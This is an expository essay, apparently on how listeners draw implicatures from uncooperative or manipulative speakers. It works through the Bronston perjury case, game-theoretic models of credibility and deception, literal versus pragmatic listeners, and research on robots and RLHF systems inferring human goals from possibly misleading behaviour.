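Asher and Lascarides also separate what a speaker is publicly committed to from what he privately believes. A prosecutor can take Bronston to have denied having an account, even if she is certain that he doesn't believe it. In their theory, a speaker commits himself both to his words and to how they connect with the conversation. Listeners look for this connection and, by default, treat a response to a question as an indirect answer. If Bronston had said "I would like some water", listeners would have found no connection, and he would have implied nothing about his accounts.

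This default needs some justification between opponents, who have no common goal to support it. Asher and Lascarides justify it by appeal to politeness and reputation. Answering a question shows that one takes the questioner seriously, and a witness who answers looks better to a judge or jury than one who refuses. So even a hostile witness has a reason to give something that sounds like an answer.

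### Safe implicatures and credible ones

An implicature is safe, in their terms, if the listener can treat it as part of the public record because the speaker cannot plausibly deny having committed himself to it. Bronston's implicature wasn't safe, because he could have said later, with some justification, that he had never denied having an account. His remark could be read as adding a fact about Swiss accounts in general to his earlier "No, sir", without answering the new question. That reading is unlikely, but it is coherent enough to support a denial.

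Suppose Bronston had instead said, "*Only* my company had an account, for about six months, in Zurich." The word "only" excludes other candidates. The sentence doesn't name them, so the listener has to infer who they are from context. But the lawyer had just asked about Bronston, so he could not plausibly claim that he wasn't one of them. If he later admitted to a personal account, he would seem to contradict himself. Asher and Lascarides think this answer would have sustained the perjury conviction.

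Safety is different from credibility, which is whether the listener should believe what the speaker is committed to. The answer with "only" would have put a denial safely on the record, but a prosecutor who knew about the Geneva account should not have believed it. The French minister Cahuzac's denial in parliament was also safe, but it was false. By contrast, the driver who hints at a bribe wants a corrupt officer to understand the offer without anyone being able to hold the driver to it.

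### Testing an implicature for safety

Asher and Lascarides model the prosecutor's decision as a game in which he doesn't know whether the witness wants to misdirect him or would rather not. The witness can mention the company's account or refuse to answer, and the prosecutor decides whether the witness has answered. The table shows the payoffs, with the prosecutor's first and Bronston's second. The last row applies only when the prosecutor tests the implicature for safety.

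| Bronston's reply and how the prosecutor takes it | Bronston wants to misdirect | Bronston would rather not |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions the company; taken as a denial | −2, 1 | 2, −1 |
| Mentions the company; not taken as an answer | 0, −1 | 0, −1 |
| Refuses to answer | 0, −2 | 0, −1 |
| Says "No" (added for the test) | 2, −3 | 2, −1 |

The prosecutor does best when a witness who isn't trying to misdirect him puts an answer on the record. He does worst when he records a denial from a witness who is misdirecting him, because he has misjudged what the witness is committed to. Most replies do a witness of either kind some harm, since the prosecutor thinks him guilty regardless. A false answer exposes him to a perjury charge, and refusing to answer makes him look untrustworthy.

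Let $p$ be the probability that Bronston wants to misdirect. If the prosecutor takes the remark about the company as a denial, he can expect

$$-2p + 2(1-p) = 2 - 4p,$$

and if he doesn't, he gets 0. He should therefore accept the denial when $p$ is below one half. Asher and Lascarides assume that it is, because most people want to seem courteous and trustworthy. A misdirecting Bronston who expects this will mention the company, which earns him 1, and not refuse, which costs him 2. The implicature therefore arises between opponents who are both acting rationally.

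To test whether the implicature is safe, the prosecutor considers another reply Bronston could have given, one that states the implied answer outright, which here is "No". A witness with no wish to misdirect might well say "No", but one who wants to misdirect almost never would, because a direct lie defeats his purpose. Bronston's failure to say "No" is therefore evidence that he wants to misdirect. If this evidence raises $p$ above one half, $2-4p$ becomes negative, and the prosecutor should stop treating the remark as a denial. An implicature is safe only if the listener's best interpretation stays the same after this update.

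Suppose that 30 of 100 witnesses want to misdirect and never say "No", and that 49 of the other 70 say it. Of the 51 who don't say "No", 30 are misdirecting, so $p$ rises from 0.3 to about 0.59 and the implicature fails the test. If only 35 of the 70 say "No", $p$ rises to about 0.46 and the implicature passes.

The result depends on how often a straightforward witness would give a plain answer. The payoffs don't determine this, because such a witness gets −1 for every reply in the table and so they give him no reason to prefer "No". Asher and Lascarides argue that he would prefer it because a plain answer is certain to be understood, while an indirect one depends on the listener. This is reasonable, but it is an assumption about how people behave, and the test depends on it.

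Cooperative speakers usually pass this test. In another example from Asher and Lascarides, a customer asks a box office for two seats in the dress circle, and the clerk replies, "I can give you two tickets together in the stalls," implying that the dress circle has no such seats. The clerk would give the same reply even if a plain "no" were an option, because both of them prefer a reply that also offers the customer somewhere to sit. Asher and Lascarides prove that, within their system, Grice's principles hold when the players believe that their preferences normally align, and that such alignment follows from the principles. A listener can normally skip the test in such a conversation, but should ask an opponent a direct follow-up question, as the Supreme Court recommended.

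### Can Grice's account be repaired?

A Gricean could say that Strong Cooperativity was never required. The philosopher Mitchell Green proposed in 1995 that speakers need to share each other's aims only as far as the conversation's purpose requires. He added that asking a question creates the purpose of getting a complete answer, if the other person can give one. Asher and Lascarides object that this purpose belongs to the questioner, and that an opponent has no reason to adopt it. Green could reply that a question requires an answer whether or not the speakers share a goal. Asher and Lascarides accept that such a rule would work, but point out that the listener would then be relying on a convention about questions and not on Grice's maxims, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as Gricean.

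Another possible reply is that witnesses must answer cooperatively because they swear to tell the whole truth. But if the oath made every implicature part of the testimony, the Supreme Court would have had no grounds for reversing Bronston's conviction. The reply also doesn't explain the case of John and Mary, since they aren't under oath.

The maxim of Relation, which doesn't mention shared goals, explains why Bronston's remark differs from "I'm six feet tall". But a partial answer or a comment on the question would also be relevant, so Relation alone can't explain why listeners hear a full answer.

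*The Grice Is Right* (Berstler, 2024) offers a more promising repair. On this view, speakers who implicate something need only present themselves as cooperative, and their listeners need not believe that they are. Berstler imagines a businessman, Sam, who launders money through personal accounts in Zurich. Yuna, a journalist who knows about these accounts, asks if he has ever had a Swiss account, and he gives Bronston's answer. To understand him, she must work out what he intends her to recognise and how he intends her to reach it. The intended reasoning starts from the premise that Sam is sharing what he knows. Yuna can follow it to his implied denial without accepting that premise.

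People do something similar with names and titles. In another of Berstler's examples, a university trustee tells a journalist that she likes the current president's view on free speech. The board secretly replaced the president that day, and she thinks the journalist doesn't know. He does, but he still realises she means the old president, because he knows what she expects him to assume.

Asher and Lascarides had already considered a related Gricean reply for an example much like John and Mary's, in which Janet tells the jealous Justin that her old boyfriend has mononucleosis. The reply is that her remark would have been an answer if the two had been cooperating. Asher and Lascarides objected that this doesn't explain what Janet conveyed in the actual, uncooperative conversation. Berstler avoids this objection by having Yuna conclude that Sam actually did mean to deny having an account, because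 he intended her to reason as if he were cooperating.

The theory also covers speakers who don't expect anyone to believe them. Don has been out all night, and his wife Betty asks whether he has seen Faye, with whom he is having an affair. "She's had Covid," he says. Don wants Betty to see that his denial is insincere, because this shows his contempt for her. Berstler explains the exchange with Robert Stalnaker's idea of common ground, which is what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they believe it. Don is keeping up a thin pretence of answering honestly. Two people who are just swearing at each other don't keep up that pretence, and Berstler doesn't think they can implicate anything to each other.

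Grice briefly suggested something similar in a late passage that Berstler quotes. He described the shared aims of a cross-examination as "spurious, apparent rather than real", and said that such exchanges still imitate cooperation.

Berstler's repair solves the original puzzle without giving up much. A listener can work out what a cooperative speaker would have meant by the words and decide separately whether to believe it. But working this out doesn't tell the listener how firmly the speaker is committed to that meaning, so the idea of safety is still useful. The two theories could disagree about a witness who openly refuses to help but happens to say something that fits the question. Berstler's account suggests that he implicates nothing, since he isn't presenting himself as cooperative. Asher and Lascarides' default rule favours treating his words as an answer unless something in the context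 blocks that reading.

### What can rational opponents tell each other?

Both theories explain how a distrusted speaker conveys something. Long before, economists had studied credibility, or whether the listener should believe what the speaker conveys. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel published a model in which a speaker knows a figure that a listener needs, but wants the listener to act on a somewhat different one. The speaker's message doesn't itself affect either party's payoff, and the listener can't check it.

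In the simplest version, the speaker knows a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The listener chooses an action and wants it to match the number. The speaker wants the action to exceed the number by a fixed amount $b$, like a department head who always wants a slightly larger budget than the department needs. If the listener believed exact figures, the speaker would exaggerate, so the listener can't rely on them.

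Vague messages can survive. Suppose $b$ is 0.1 and the speaker says only "low" or "high", with the dividing line at 0.3. On hearing "low", the listener does best to choose 0.15, the middle of that range, and on hearing "high", 0.65. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 would like an action of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so he doesn't mind which message he sends. Below 0.3 he prefers the result of saying "low", and above it the result of saying "high". He therefore has no reason to lie. In general, the speaker can credibly distinguish $N$ ranges only if

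$$2N(N-1)\,b < 1.$$

When $b$, the divergence between the speaker's and listener's interests, is 0.05, the speaker can distinguish three ranges, and when it is 0.1, only two. Once it reaches 0.25, the listener can learn nothing from him. The more their interests diverge, the less he can tell the listener, even when both would gain from better communication.

When a speaker and listener are fully rational and know that their aims are completely opposed, neither can expect to mislead the other. Suppose Ann hides a coin in one hand and says whatever she likes, and Ben wins the coin if he then guesses which hand it is in. If her words helped him guess right more than half the time, she would do better to say something else, and if they made him guess wrong more than half the time, he would do better to ignore her. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, Ben wins half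 the time, just as if Ann had said nothing.

But people do mislead their opponents. *Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) addresses this puzzle with models of deception and gullibility. One way to explain it is to drop the assumption that the players know each other's aims. The prosecutor in Asher and Lascarides' first game is rational, but he can't tell which kind of witness he faces. If only three witnesses in ten want to misdirect, he does best to accept the denial, and those three mislead him. Bayesian models of motive describe how a listener could infer a speaker's aims from their words.

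Another way out is to limit how far people reason about each other. Franke, de Jager and van Rooij (2012) use game theory in *Relevance in cooperation and conflict* to study implicatures when speakers and listeners are only partly cooperative, or not at all. They allow for deception by having players reason only a few steps ahead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places their work among models in which each player works out a best response to a less sophisticated opponent. Such models often start with a listener who takes sentences literally. To see how trust can be exploited, one can instead start with a housemate who tells the shampoo's owner as much as he can, and an owner who expects this of him. As before, the housemate says only true things.

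- **Level 0:** The housemate says "all" if he used the whole bottle and "some" if he used part of it. The owner expects this and takes "some" to mean "not all".
- **Level 1:** The housemate expects a level-0 owner, so he says "some" even when he has emptied the bottle. A level-1 owner expects a level-0 housemate, and so still takes "some" to mean "not all".
- **Level 2:** The owner expects a level-1 housemate, who says "some" in either case. The word now tells the owner nothing about how much is left. A level-2 housemate expects a level-1 owner who still trusts him, so he goes on saying "some".

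A housemate at level 1 or above can mislead an owner at level 0 or 1. Higher levels don't change what either of them does, because even with a wary owner, "some" serves a guilty housemate better than "all". In the coin example, where Ann can lie, she and Ben never settle on fixed behavior. Ben believes her, so she lies. He then guesses the opposite of what she says, so she tells the truth, which gives him a reason to believe her again.

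Reasoning further ahead isn't always better. A level-2 owner with an honest housemate learns nothing when the housemate truthfully says "some", and may go out to buy shampoo unnecessarily. The best level is one step above the other person's, but that person's level is hard to judge. Experimenters can set it by choosing how the other player behaves.

*The Tiglath Pileser principle and models of persuasion* (2026) also models players who differ in how strategically they think. Its non-strategic speaker follows a fixed rule about what to announce in each situation, and its non-strategic listener assumes that the speaker is honest. A strategic speaker who knows this can announce anything and still be believed. But a strategic listener who knows a non-strategic speaker's rule has the advantage over that speaker.

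### When a jury is listening

In a courtroom or a televised debate, the speakers often don't need to persuade each other. Berstler points out that a guilty defendant can try to deceive the jury even when the prosecutor knows the truth. The defendant still has to seem cooperative towards the prosecutor, because an innocent person would cooperate. The prosecutor understands his implicatures because everyone can see what impression he wants to make.

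Asher, Soumya Paul and Antoine Venant later modelled such conversations as message exchange games. Two players take turns adding to a conversation, and each contribution includes its connections to what came before. A third party, the Jury, decides whether each player has achieved their goals. It can stand for a real jury, voters or anyone else whose opinion matters to the speakers. In a later version, the Jury scores the players' moves during the conversation. Researchers now use courtroom exchanges to test how well language models follow this kind of contest.

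Message exchange games have no fixed last turn, so Bronston's opponent can always return to his remark. If Bronston had known that the remark would end the questioning, he could have left the false impression in place without risk. But a player who evades a question or contradicts himself in these games has to consider how it will look if the other side points it out later.

An opponent also gains more from a follow-up question when a jury is present. At the actual hearing, a second question about personal accounts would have forced Bronston to admit to the account, lie or refuse to answer. In front of a jury, it would also have drawn attention to his evasion. The reporter who told Sheehan that he hadn't answered her question still got no answer, but she drew her audience's attention to his evasion.

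The result about total conflict still holds between the two opponents, but it doesn't extend to the jurors. They want to find out what happened, and so does an innocent defendant, so they have reason to listen to what a defendant says. A guilty defendant can exploit this by answering as an innocent one would.

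## Is a listener that draws implicatures easier to mislead than a literal one?

A juror who ignored everything defendants imply but don't say would not be misled this way. From Bronston's answer, this juror would learn that the company once had an account in Zurich and nothing about Bronston's own accounts. But the juror would also miss what innocent defendants imply, which is usually true.

A pragmatic listener tends to end up further from the truth than a literal one when the speaker says only true things but wants to mislead, and closer to it when the speaker is cooperative. So which listener does better overall depends on how many speakers are manipulative, and in the shampoo example we can calculate how many it takes for the literal listener to do better.

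### What "some" costs each listener

The following calculation is an illustration, not an estimate of how real speakers behave. As before, the housemate is equally likely to have used part of the bottle or all of it, and he says either "some" or "all". If he has emptied the bottle, a cooperative housemate with rationality parameter $\alpha = 1$ says "all" two-thirds of the time. A manipulative housemate always says "some", which is true in both cases.

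Suppose the bottle is empty and the owner hears "some". The literal listener gives the truth a probability of 0.5, while the pragmatic listener gives it 0.25, or only 1/18 if $\alpha$ is 4. If there is shampoo left, the literal listener still gives the truth 0.5, but the pragmatic listener gives it 0.75, or 17/18 if $\alpha$ is 4.

To compare these gains and losses, one needs a way to score beliefs. A common choice is log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the listener gave to the true state:

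$$\text{loss} = -\ln P(\text{true state})$$

Log loss is 0 for a listener who gave the truth a probability of 1, and 0.693 for one who gave it 0.5. The loss grows without limit as that probability approaches zero, so confident mistakes produce large losses.

With a cooperative housemate and $\alpha = 1$, the pragmatic listener's loss is $-\ln 0.75 = 0.288$ when part of the shampoo is gone. When all of it is gone, the housemate says "all" two times in three, for a loss of 0, and "some" one time in three, for a loss of $-\ln 0.25 = 1.386$. The average loss in that state is 0.462, and the mean over the two states is 0.375. The same steps give the other entries in the table.

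| Housemate | Literal listener's loss | Pragmatic listener's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.462 | 0.375 |
| Manipulative, listener assumes $\alpha = 1$ | 0.693 | 0.837 |
| Cooperative, $\alpha = 4$ | 0.367 | 0.114 |
| Manipulative, listener assumes $\alpha = 4$ | 0.693 | 1.474 |

If a share $m$ of housemates is manipulative and the listener can't tell which, the two listeners do equally well at $\alpha = 1$ when

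$$0.375(1-m) + 0.837m = 0.462(1-m) + 0.693m.$$

This gives $m \approx 0.38$, so the literal listener does better once more than about 38 per cent of housemates are manipulative. At $\alpha = 4$ the threshold falls to about 25 per cent.

The share of manipulative housemates at which the literal listener does better falls as $\alpha$ rises, because the pragmatic listener's losses grow faster than its gains. Going from $\alpha = 1$ to $\alpha = 4$ roughly triples its advantage with a cooperative housemate, from 0.087 to 0.253, but multiplies its disadvantage with a manipulative one by more than five, from 0.144 to 0.781. A cooperative speaker can at most make the listener certain of the truth, which here limits the average gain to 0.347. The loss from being nearly certain of something false has no upper limit. At $\alpha = 10$, the literal listener does better when 11 per cent of housemates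 are manipulative.

### How much depends on the assumptions

Log loss is one of several reasonable ways to score a listener. Squared error, the square of the gap between 1 and the probability given to the true state, penalises confident mistakes less. Another option is to count wrong guesses, with the literal listener tossing a coin after hearing "some". Or the owner might use the answer to decide whether to buy shampoo on the way home, where buying an unnecessary bottle is a loss of 1 and going without is a loss of 2. The literal listener, at even odds, would buy a bottle, and the pragmatic listener would not.

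| How one scores the listeners | Break-even share, $\alpha = 1$ | Break-even share, $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 38% | 25% |
| Squared error | 40% | 35% |
| Cost of the shopping decision | 25% | 47% |
| Wrong guesses | Literal listener never better | Literal listener never better |

For the shopping decision, the break-even share rises with $\alpha$. The pragmatic listener doesn't go to the shop at either value of $\alpha$, so more confidence in "not all" does no further harm, while cooperative housemates at $\alpha = 4$ are more likely to say "all" when the bottle is empty. The warning against relying heavily on cooperation therefore applies when overconfidence harms the listener, for example when someone bets more on a belief the more certain they are of it.

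The starting probabilities matter less. If the owner knows that this housemate finishes the bottle 80 per cent of the time, the break-even share under log loss is 35 per cent at $\alpha = 1$. If he finishes it 20 per cent of the time, the share is 40 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the housemate never lies. If he emptied the bottle and said "I haven't touched it", both listeners would rule out the truth. Literal listeners can also be misled by true statements. Suppose that sound houses pass 80 per cent of surveys and unsound ones 40 per cent, and a buyer starts at even odds. If the seller reports two good surveys and hides a bad one, even a literal buyer will be 80 per cent confident that the house is sound, while the full record would support only 57 per cent. The buyer draws no implicature, but takes two true facts as evidence without asking how the seller selected them.

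The literal listener avoids being misled by implicatures but also misses what honest speakers imply. However reliable the housemate is, "some" leaves the owner at even odds until somebody asks a further question. A vigilant listener, who allows for the speaker's motives, can draw implicatures without believing all of them.

### Robots that learn from teachers

A similar question arises for machines that learn what people want. Programmers often find it difficult to specify a machine's goal exactly, so researchers have built systems that infer the goal from what a person does. Such a system needs a model of the person, and the model can be wrong. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse: to treat ordinary behaviour as teaching or to treat teaching as ordinary behaviour. They defined four characters:

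- A literal human just pursues the goal.
- A literal robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is literal.
- A pedagogic human acts so as to teach the goal to a literal robot.
- A pedagogic robot infers the goal on the assumption that the human is pedagogic.

The pedagogic robot corresponds to the pragmatic listener. The literal robot does slightly more than a literal listener, because it reasons about why someone with a given goal would act in a certain way, but it doesn't assume that the person is trying to tell it anything.

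In their example, a robot watches someone walk to a destination and has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. The pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a literal human is equally likely to take either route, while a pedagogic human always crosses the grass to show that this is allowed. If the human takes the pavement, a literal robot that started at even odds becomes two-thirds sure that the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot becomes certain, because a teacher would have crossed the grass if that were allowed. The reasoning is the same as with "some", and it goes wrong in the same way if the human was not teaching.

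Milli and Dragan proved a ranking for every game in which the human and the robot receive the same payoff. Write $V$ for that payoff, with P for pedagogic, L for literal and the human's letter first, so that $V_{PL}$ is the payoff when a pedagogic human meets a literal robot:

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}$$

The proof takes one step for each inequality. The pedagogic robot responds as well as possible to a pedagogic human, so no other robot does better with that human. The pedagogic human does at least as well with a literal robot as the literal human does, because the pedagogic human is trying to teach that robot. The literal robot responds as well as possible to a literal human, so the pedagogic robot can't do better with that human. The theorem requires only that people's attempts at teaching don't make things worse, not that people are fully rational.

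It follows that a literal robot with a pedagogic human never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal human. Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is more robust. This is true in the worst case, which for either robot is a literal human. But a designer chooses the robot, not the human, and the theorem doesn't show that wrongly choosing a pedagogic robot reduces performance more than wrongly choosing a literal one. The pedagogic robot does at least as well as the literal one when the human is pedagogic. As in the shampoo example, which robot does better on average depends on the mix of literal and pedagogic people it works with.

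### When people tried to teach

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 online participants. Each participant moved through a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or took away 2 points per step, so there were eight possible sets of rules. Some participants earned money only for their own points. Others knew that a learner would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and they also earned money for the learner's points. The participants who were teaching often visited several safe colours and looped over safe tiles.

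The "robots" were programs that watched a demonstration and guessed which of the eight sets of rules applied. As the theorem predicts, the pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. The pedagogic robot also did slightly worse than the literal robot when people were trying to teach, though it should have had the advantage there. That difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that a literal robot learns more from teachers. But the expected benefit of assuming a teacher did not appear, even though Milli and Dragan had taken their model of teaching from cognitive science and used settings that earlier researchers had matched to these demonstrations.

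The programs worked as intended. When Milli and Dragan replaced the participants with simulated humans who followed the model exactly, the pedagogic robot outperformed the literal one. Real teachers must therefore have differed from the model in some way that lowered the pedagogic robot's performance more than the literal one's.

Milli and Dragan's explanation is that people vary in how much they teach. The literal model better described 89.7 per cent of the participants who were only playing, but the pedagogic model better described only 70.0 per cent of those who were supposed to be teaching. When simulated humans followed the pedagogic model 70 per cent of the time, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot's accuracy also fell to 90 per cent when each simulated person mixed the two kinds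 of behaviour in the proportion that best fitted one of the real teachers.

This accounts for only part of the result. At 90 per cent, the pedagogic robot would still have beaten the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in unidentified ways. Milli and Dragan think these unknown departures are the best reason to prefer the literal robot. Their preference is reasonable on this evidence, but the evidence comes from one kind of task and one model of teaching.

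Milli and Dragan tried to improve the pedagogic robot by giving it a model of people that mixed literal and pedagogic behaviour. The mixed model predicted what the teachers did far better than either pure model, but the robot's guesses about the rules did not improve.

They also proved that a model can predict behaviour better and still lead to worse inferences about goals. In their example, people have one of two goals, and one of the possible actions is compatible with both. Three observations come from people with the first goal and six from people with the second. The ambiguous action accounts for one of the three and two of the six. One model correctly predicts that a third of people with either goal take the ambiguous action, so a robot that uses it and has no prior preference considers both goals equally likely when it sees that action. Another model wrongly predicts that two-thirds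 of people with the second goal take that action, so the same robot using this model considers the second goal twice as likely as the first. Two of the three ambiguous actions did come from people with the second goal, so the less accurate model gives the true goals a higher probability overall (0.148 against 0.125).

The less accurate model gives better inferences only because it makes up for another mistake. The robot assumes that both goals are equally common, but twice as many of the observations come from people with the second goal. If the robot used the correct proportions, the more accurate model would give the better inferences. But designers rarely know that everything else in their system is correct, so they can't assume that improving one part will help.

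### Later replies

Milli and Dragan studied movements on a grid, where teaching is unusual. People talking to a learner are more obviously trying to communicate. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) tested the question with language in *How to talk so AI will learn*. They asked 99 participants to act as mushroom guides and give each of 28 tourists one piece of advice. The advice could be an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or a description of a feature's value, such as that blue mushrooms are bad. Each tourist would visit one patch of mushrooms that the guide could see and up to three that the guide could not. Participants preferred instructions when the tourist would visit only one patch and descriptions when there were more.

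A literal listener either followed the instruction or believed the description, and inferred nothing more from it. The pragmatic listeners worked backwards from the advice to what the guide must have known about all the mushrooms, which required some idea of how many patches the guide had in mind. The table gives the average reward each listener would earn on future patches.

| Listener | Average future reward |
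|---|---|
| Literal | 0.79 |
| Pragmatic, assumes a fixed number of patches | 0.83 or 0.91, depending on the number |
| Pragmatic, told the true number | 0.93 |
| Pragmatic, infers the number from the advice | 0.94 |

Every pragmatic listener did better than the literal one, even those that assumed the wrong number of patches for many of the guides. The listener that inferred the number did slightly better than the one told the true number, which Sumers and colleagues attribute to participants not following the theory perfectly. Some participants presumably gave advice for one patch when they should have considered four, and the listener that inferred the number could adjust for this.

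But the benefit came mainly from instructions. The pragmatic listeners expected guides to say whatever would lead to the best choices, even if that meant exaggerating how good a feature was. The participants acting as guides regularly chose the accurate description instead. This experiment therefore tested listeners with a wrong model of the speaker, but the error was a safe one because the guides were more honest than the listeners assumed.

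A mismatch between speaker and listener can also be nearly harmless. In *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels*, artificial speakers describe images to listeners. When the speaker spelled things out, the pragmatic listener, which expects concise hints, identified 85.6 per cent of the images and the literal listener 85.5 per cent. A speaker who says more than the listener needs leaves little room for a wrong inference. With the more concise speaker, the pragmatic listener did better than the literal one, by 81.2 to 80.5 per cent.

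A literal robot can be impossible to correct, which is the most direct challenge to Milli and Dragan's advice. In Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a structure, with two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape is wanted, and the person moves first.

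Someone who wants A must place a block at the side. Someone who wants B could do that too, or could place one on top. If the robot's initial probability for A is $b$, then after it sees a block at the side, the literal robot's probability for A rises to

$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

When $b$ is below one third, this is below one half, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes B. It also completes B if the person starts by placing a block on top, so someone who wants A can't get it from this robot. A pragmatic robot reasons that a person who wanted B would have placed the block on top to make that clear, so it takes a block at the side as a request for A, whatever it believed at first.

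Applying both robots to this example clarifies the disagreement. Suppose $b$ is 0.2 and one person in five really wants A.

| | Person signals the goal | Person doesn't think about signalling |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic robot | Right shape 100% of the time | 60% |
| Literal robot | 80% | 80% |

These figures agree with Milli and Dragan's ranking. The pragmatic robot fails when someone who wants B casually starts at the side, which happens half the time. It does better on average only if more than half of the people signal. But the literal robot gets its 80 per cent by always succeeding with people who want B and always failing with people who want A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that a pragmatic robot is better even if its model of people is inaccurate, because people can steer it. The argument is good where users can learn how the robot will interpret their actions. Their proof assumes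 highly rational people and a task where they lose nothing by signalling, and they tested it only in simulation.

### Speakers who differ from the model and speakers who exploit it

Everyone in these studies wanted the robot or listener to succeed. At worst, they behaved in ways it didn't expect. A manipulative speaker also behaves unexpectedly, but chooses what to say for its effect on the listener. To see how much this matters in the shampoo example, suppose a careless housemate picks at random between the true things he could say, so he says "some" half the time when the bottle is empty.

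| Housemate | Says "some" when the bottle is empty | Literal listener's loss | Pragmatic listener's loss, assuming $\alpha = 1$ | Pragmatic listener's loss, assuming $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, $\alpha = 1$ | 1/3 of the time | 0.462 | 0.375 | 0.510 |
| Careless | 1/2 of the time | 0.520 | 0.490 | 0.751 |
| Manipulative | Always | 0.693 | 0.837 | 1.474 |

A pragmatic listener who assumes $\alpha = 1$ still does better than a literal one when every housemate is careless. He does worse than the literal one with the manipulative housemate, because that housemate says "some" every time it would mislead. A listener who makes the stronger assumption that $\alpha = 4$ does worse than the literal one even with cooperative housemates, if they are less exacting than he supposes.

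Research on inferring goals from behaviour, known as inverse reinforcement learning, has produced similar results. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved that a robot's model of a person can be arbitrarily close to the person's actual behaviour and still lead the robot to a very wrong conclusion about the person's goal. In their construction, the person departs from the model in exactly the actions that the robot happens to observe, which they consider unlikely in practice.

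They also proved a reassuring result. If $\theta^*$ stands for the person's true goal and $\tilde\theta$ for the robot's estimate, then under certain conditions

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\, D,$$

where $D$ measures how far the person's real behaviour is from the model on average, and $c$ is a positive constant. Halving the error in the model then halves this limit on the error in the inferred goal. The main condition is that people respond smoothly to changes in what they value. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for example, shouldn't switch to vanilla when chocolate becomes more valuable to them.

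Hong and colleagues simulated people who underestimated chance or overvalued immediate rewards, and found that small errors in the model of the person led to only small errors in the inferred goal. They found the same when they built a policy from ten people's attempts to land a simulated spacecraft. These people often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity, but their mistakes had nothing to do with what the robot would infer. A manipulative speaker deliberately departs from the listener's model wherever that changes the listener's conclusion most, as the worst-case construction does mathematically, so these reassuring results are not evidence about manipulative speakers.

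Other researchers are less optimistic, even about people who don't wish to mislead. According to Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, very mild errors in the model of behaviour can lead to very large errors about goals. Hong and colleagues' limit is compatible with this because it holds only under their conditions. They describe a simple navigation problem where the smoothness condition fails, and they leave aside cases where several goals would explain the same behaviour equally well.

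The choice of model matters too. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) compares a model in which people always act optimally with one in which they only tend to choose better actions. Inference with the optimal model tolerates no error in the model, while inference with the noisier one tolerates many kinds. The shampoo example shows the same pattern, since a higher $\alpha$ means a less noisy speaker and the listener who assumes $\alpha = 4$ suffers most from careless housemates.

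But allowing for random errors does not replace knowing how people go wrong. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a robot that wrongly assumed people were noisy but rational lost far more accuracy from that assumption than from the irrational behaviour itself. For example, one simulated person is short-sighted and walks to a poor reward nearby because a better one is too far away to consider. The robot infers that the nearby reward is almost as good as the distant one.

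Developers train language models partly by having people compare outputs, then training the model to produce what they prefer. Here, too, people may not behave as the system assumes, even when they aren't trying to exploit it. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives the example of a person who compares two routes for a self-driving car, one of which runs along the edge of a cliff. The person may prefer that route because they believe the trained car will drive perfectly. If it doesn't, following this preference could be catastrophic. The paper also reports an experiment in which changing people's beliefs about what the system could do changed their preferences.

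Other people give false feedback on purpose. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study a group of people who each want the trained system to suit them. One existing method learns from the group's comparisons and is designed to maximise average satisfaction. The researchers prove that a single strategic person can make its result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In their example, this person disagrees strongly with everyone else and claims to care a great deal about a feature that matters to nobody. The method treats the claim as true, which gives the person much more influence over the result.

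A method is strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting what they want. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ people, any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case at most $1/k$ of the best possible average satisfaction. This is because, by a classic theorem about voting, a rule that nobody can manipulate must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options, so it ignores most of what people want. The literal listener makes a similar tradeoff by ignoring implicatures. Under further assumptions about the task, however, Kleine Buening and colleagues can do much better by taking the median of what people's answers imply, because one extreme report can't move a median far. Their method leaves people only a small incentive to misreport, and its results approach the best possible as the number of people and the amount of data grow.

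Speakers who exploit a listener also respond to how much that listener trusts them. *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying* (Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which participants played a pirate who had to give an explorer a true hint about buried treasure without revealing which of four maps was genuine. They could choose a hint that pointed to a wrong map or one that favoured none of them. Participants chose the misleading hint far more often when the explorer believed it came from a teammate than when the explorer suspected an opponent. In an earlier version of the experiment, participants knew only how many of the pirate's six crew members were deceptive, and that number had no detectable effect on their choices. Ransom and colleagues suggest that people may struggle to keep track of a listener's suspicion unless it is obvious.

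If speakers do respond to trust in this way, the break-even shares for the shampoo example favor the pragmatic listener too much, because they are based on a fixed number of manipulative housemates. A housemate who gains nothing by saying "some" to a literal owner has a reason to start saying it once he learns that the owner will infer "not all".

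## How can a listener allow for the speaker's motives?

A vigilant listener works out what the speaker is implying, then lets the speaker's likely motives decide how far to believe it.

### Doubting knowledge and doubting motives

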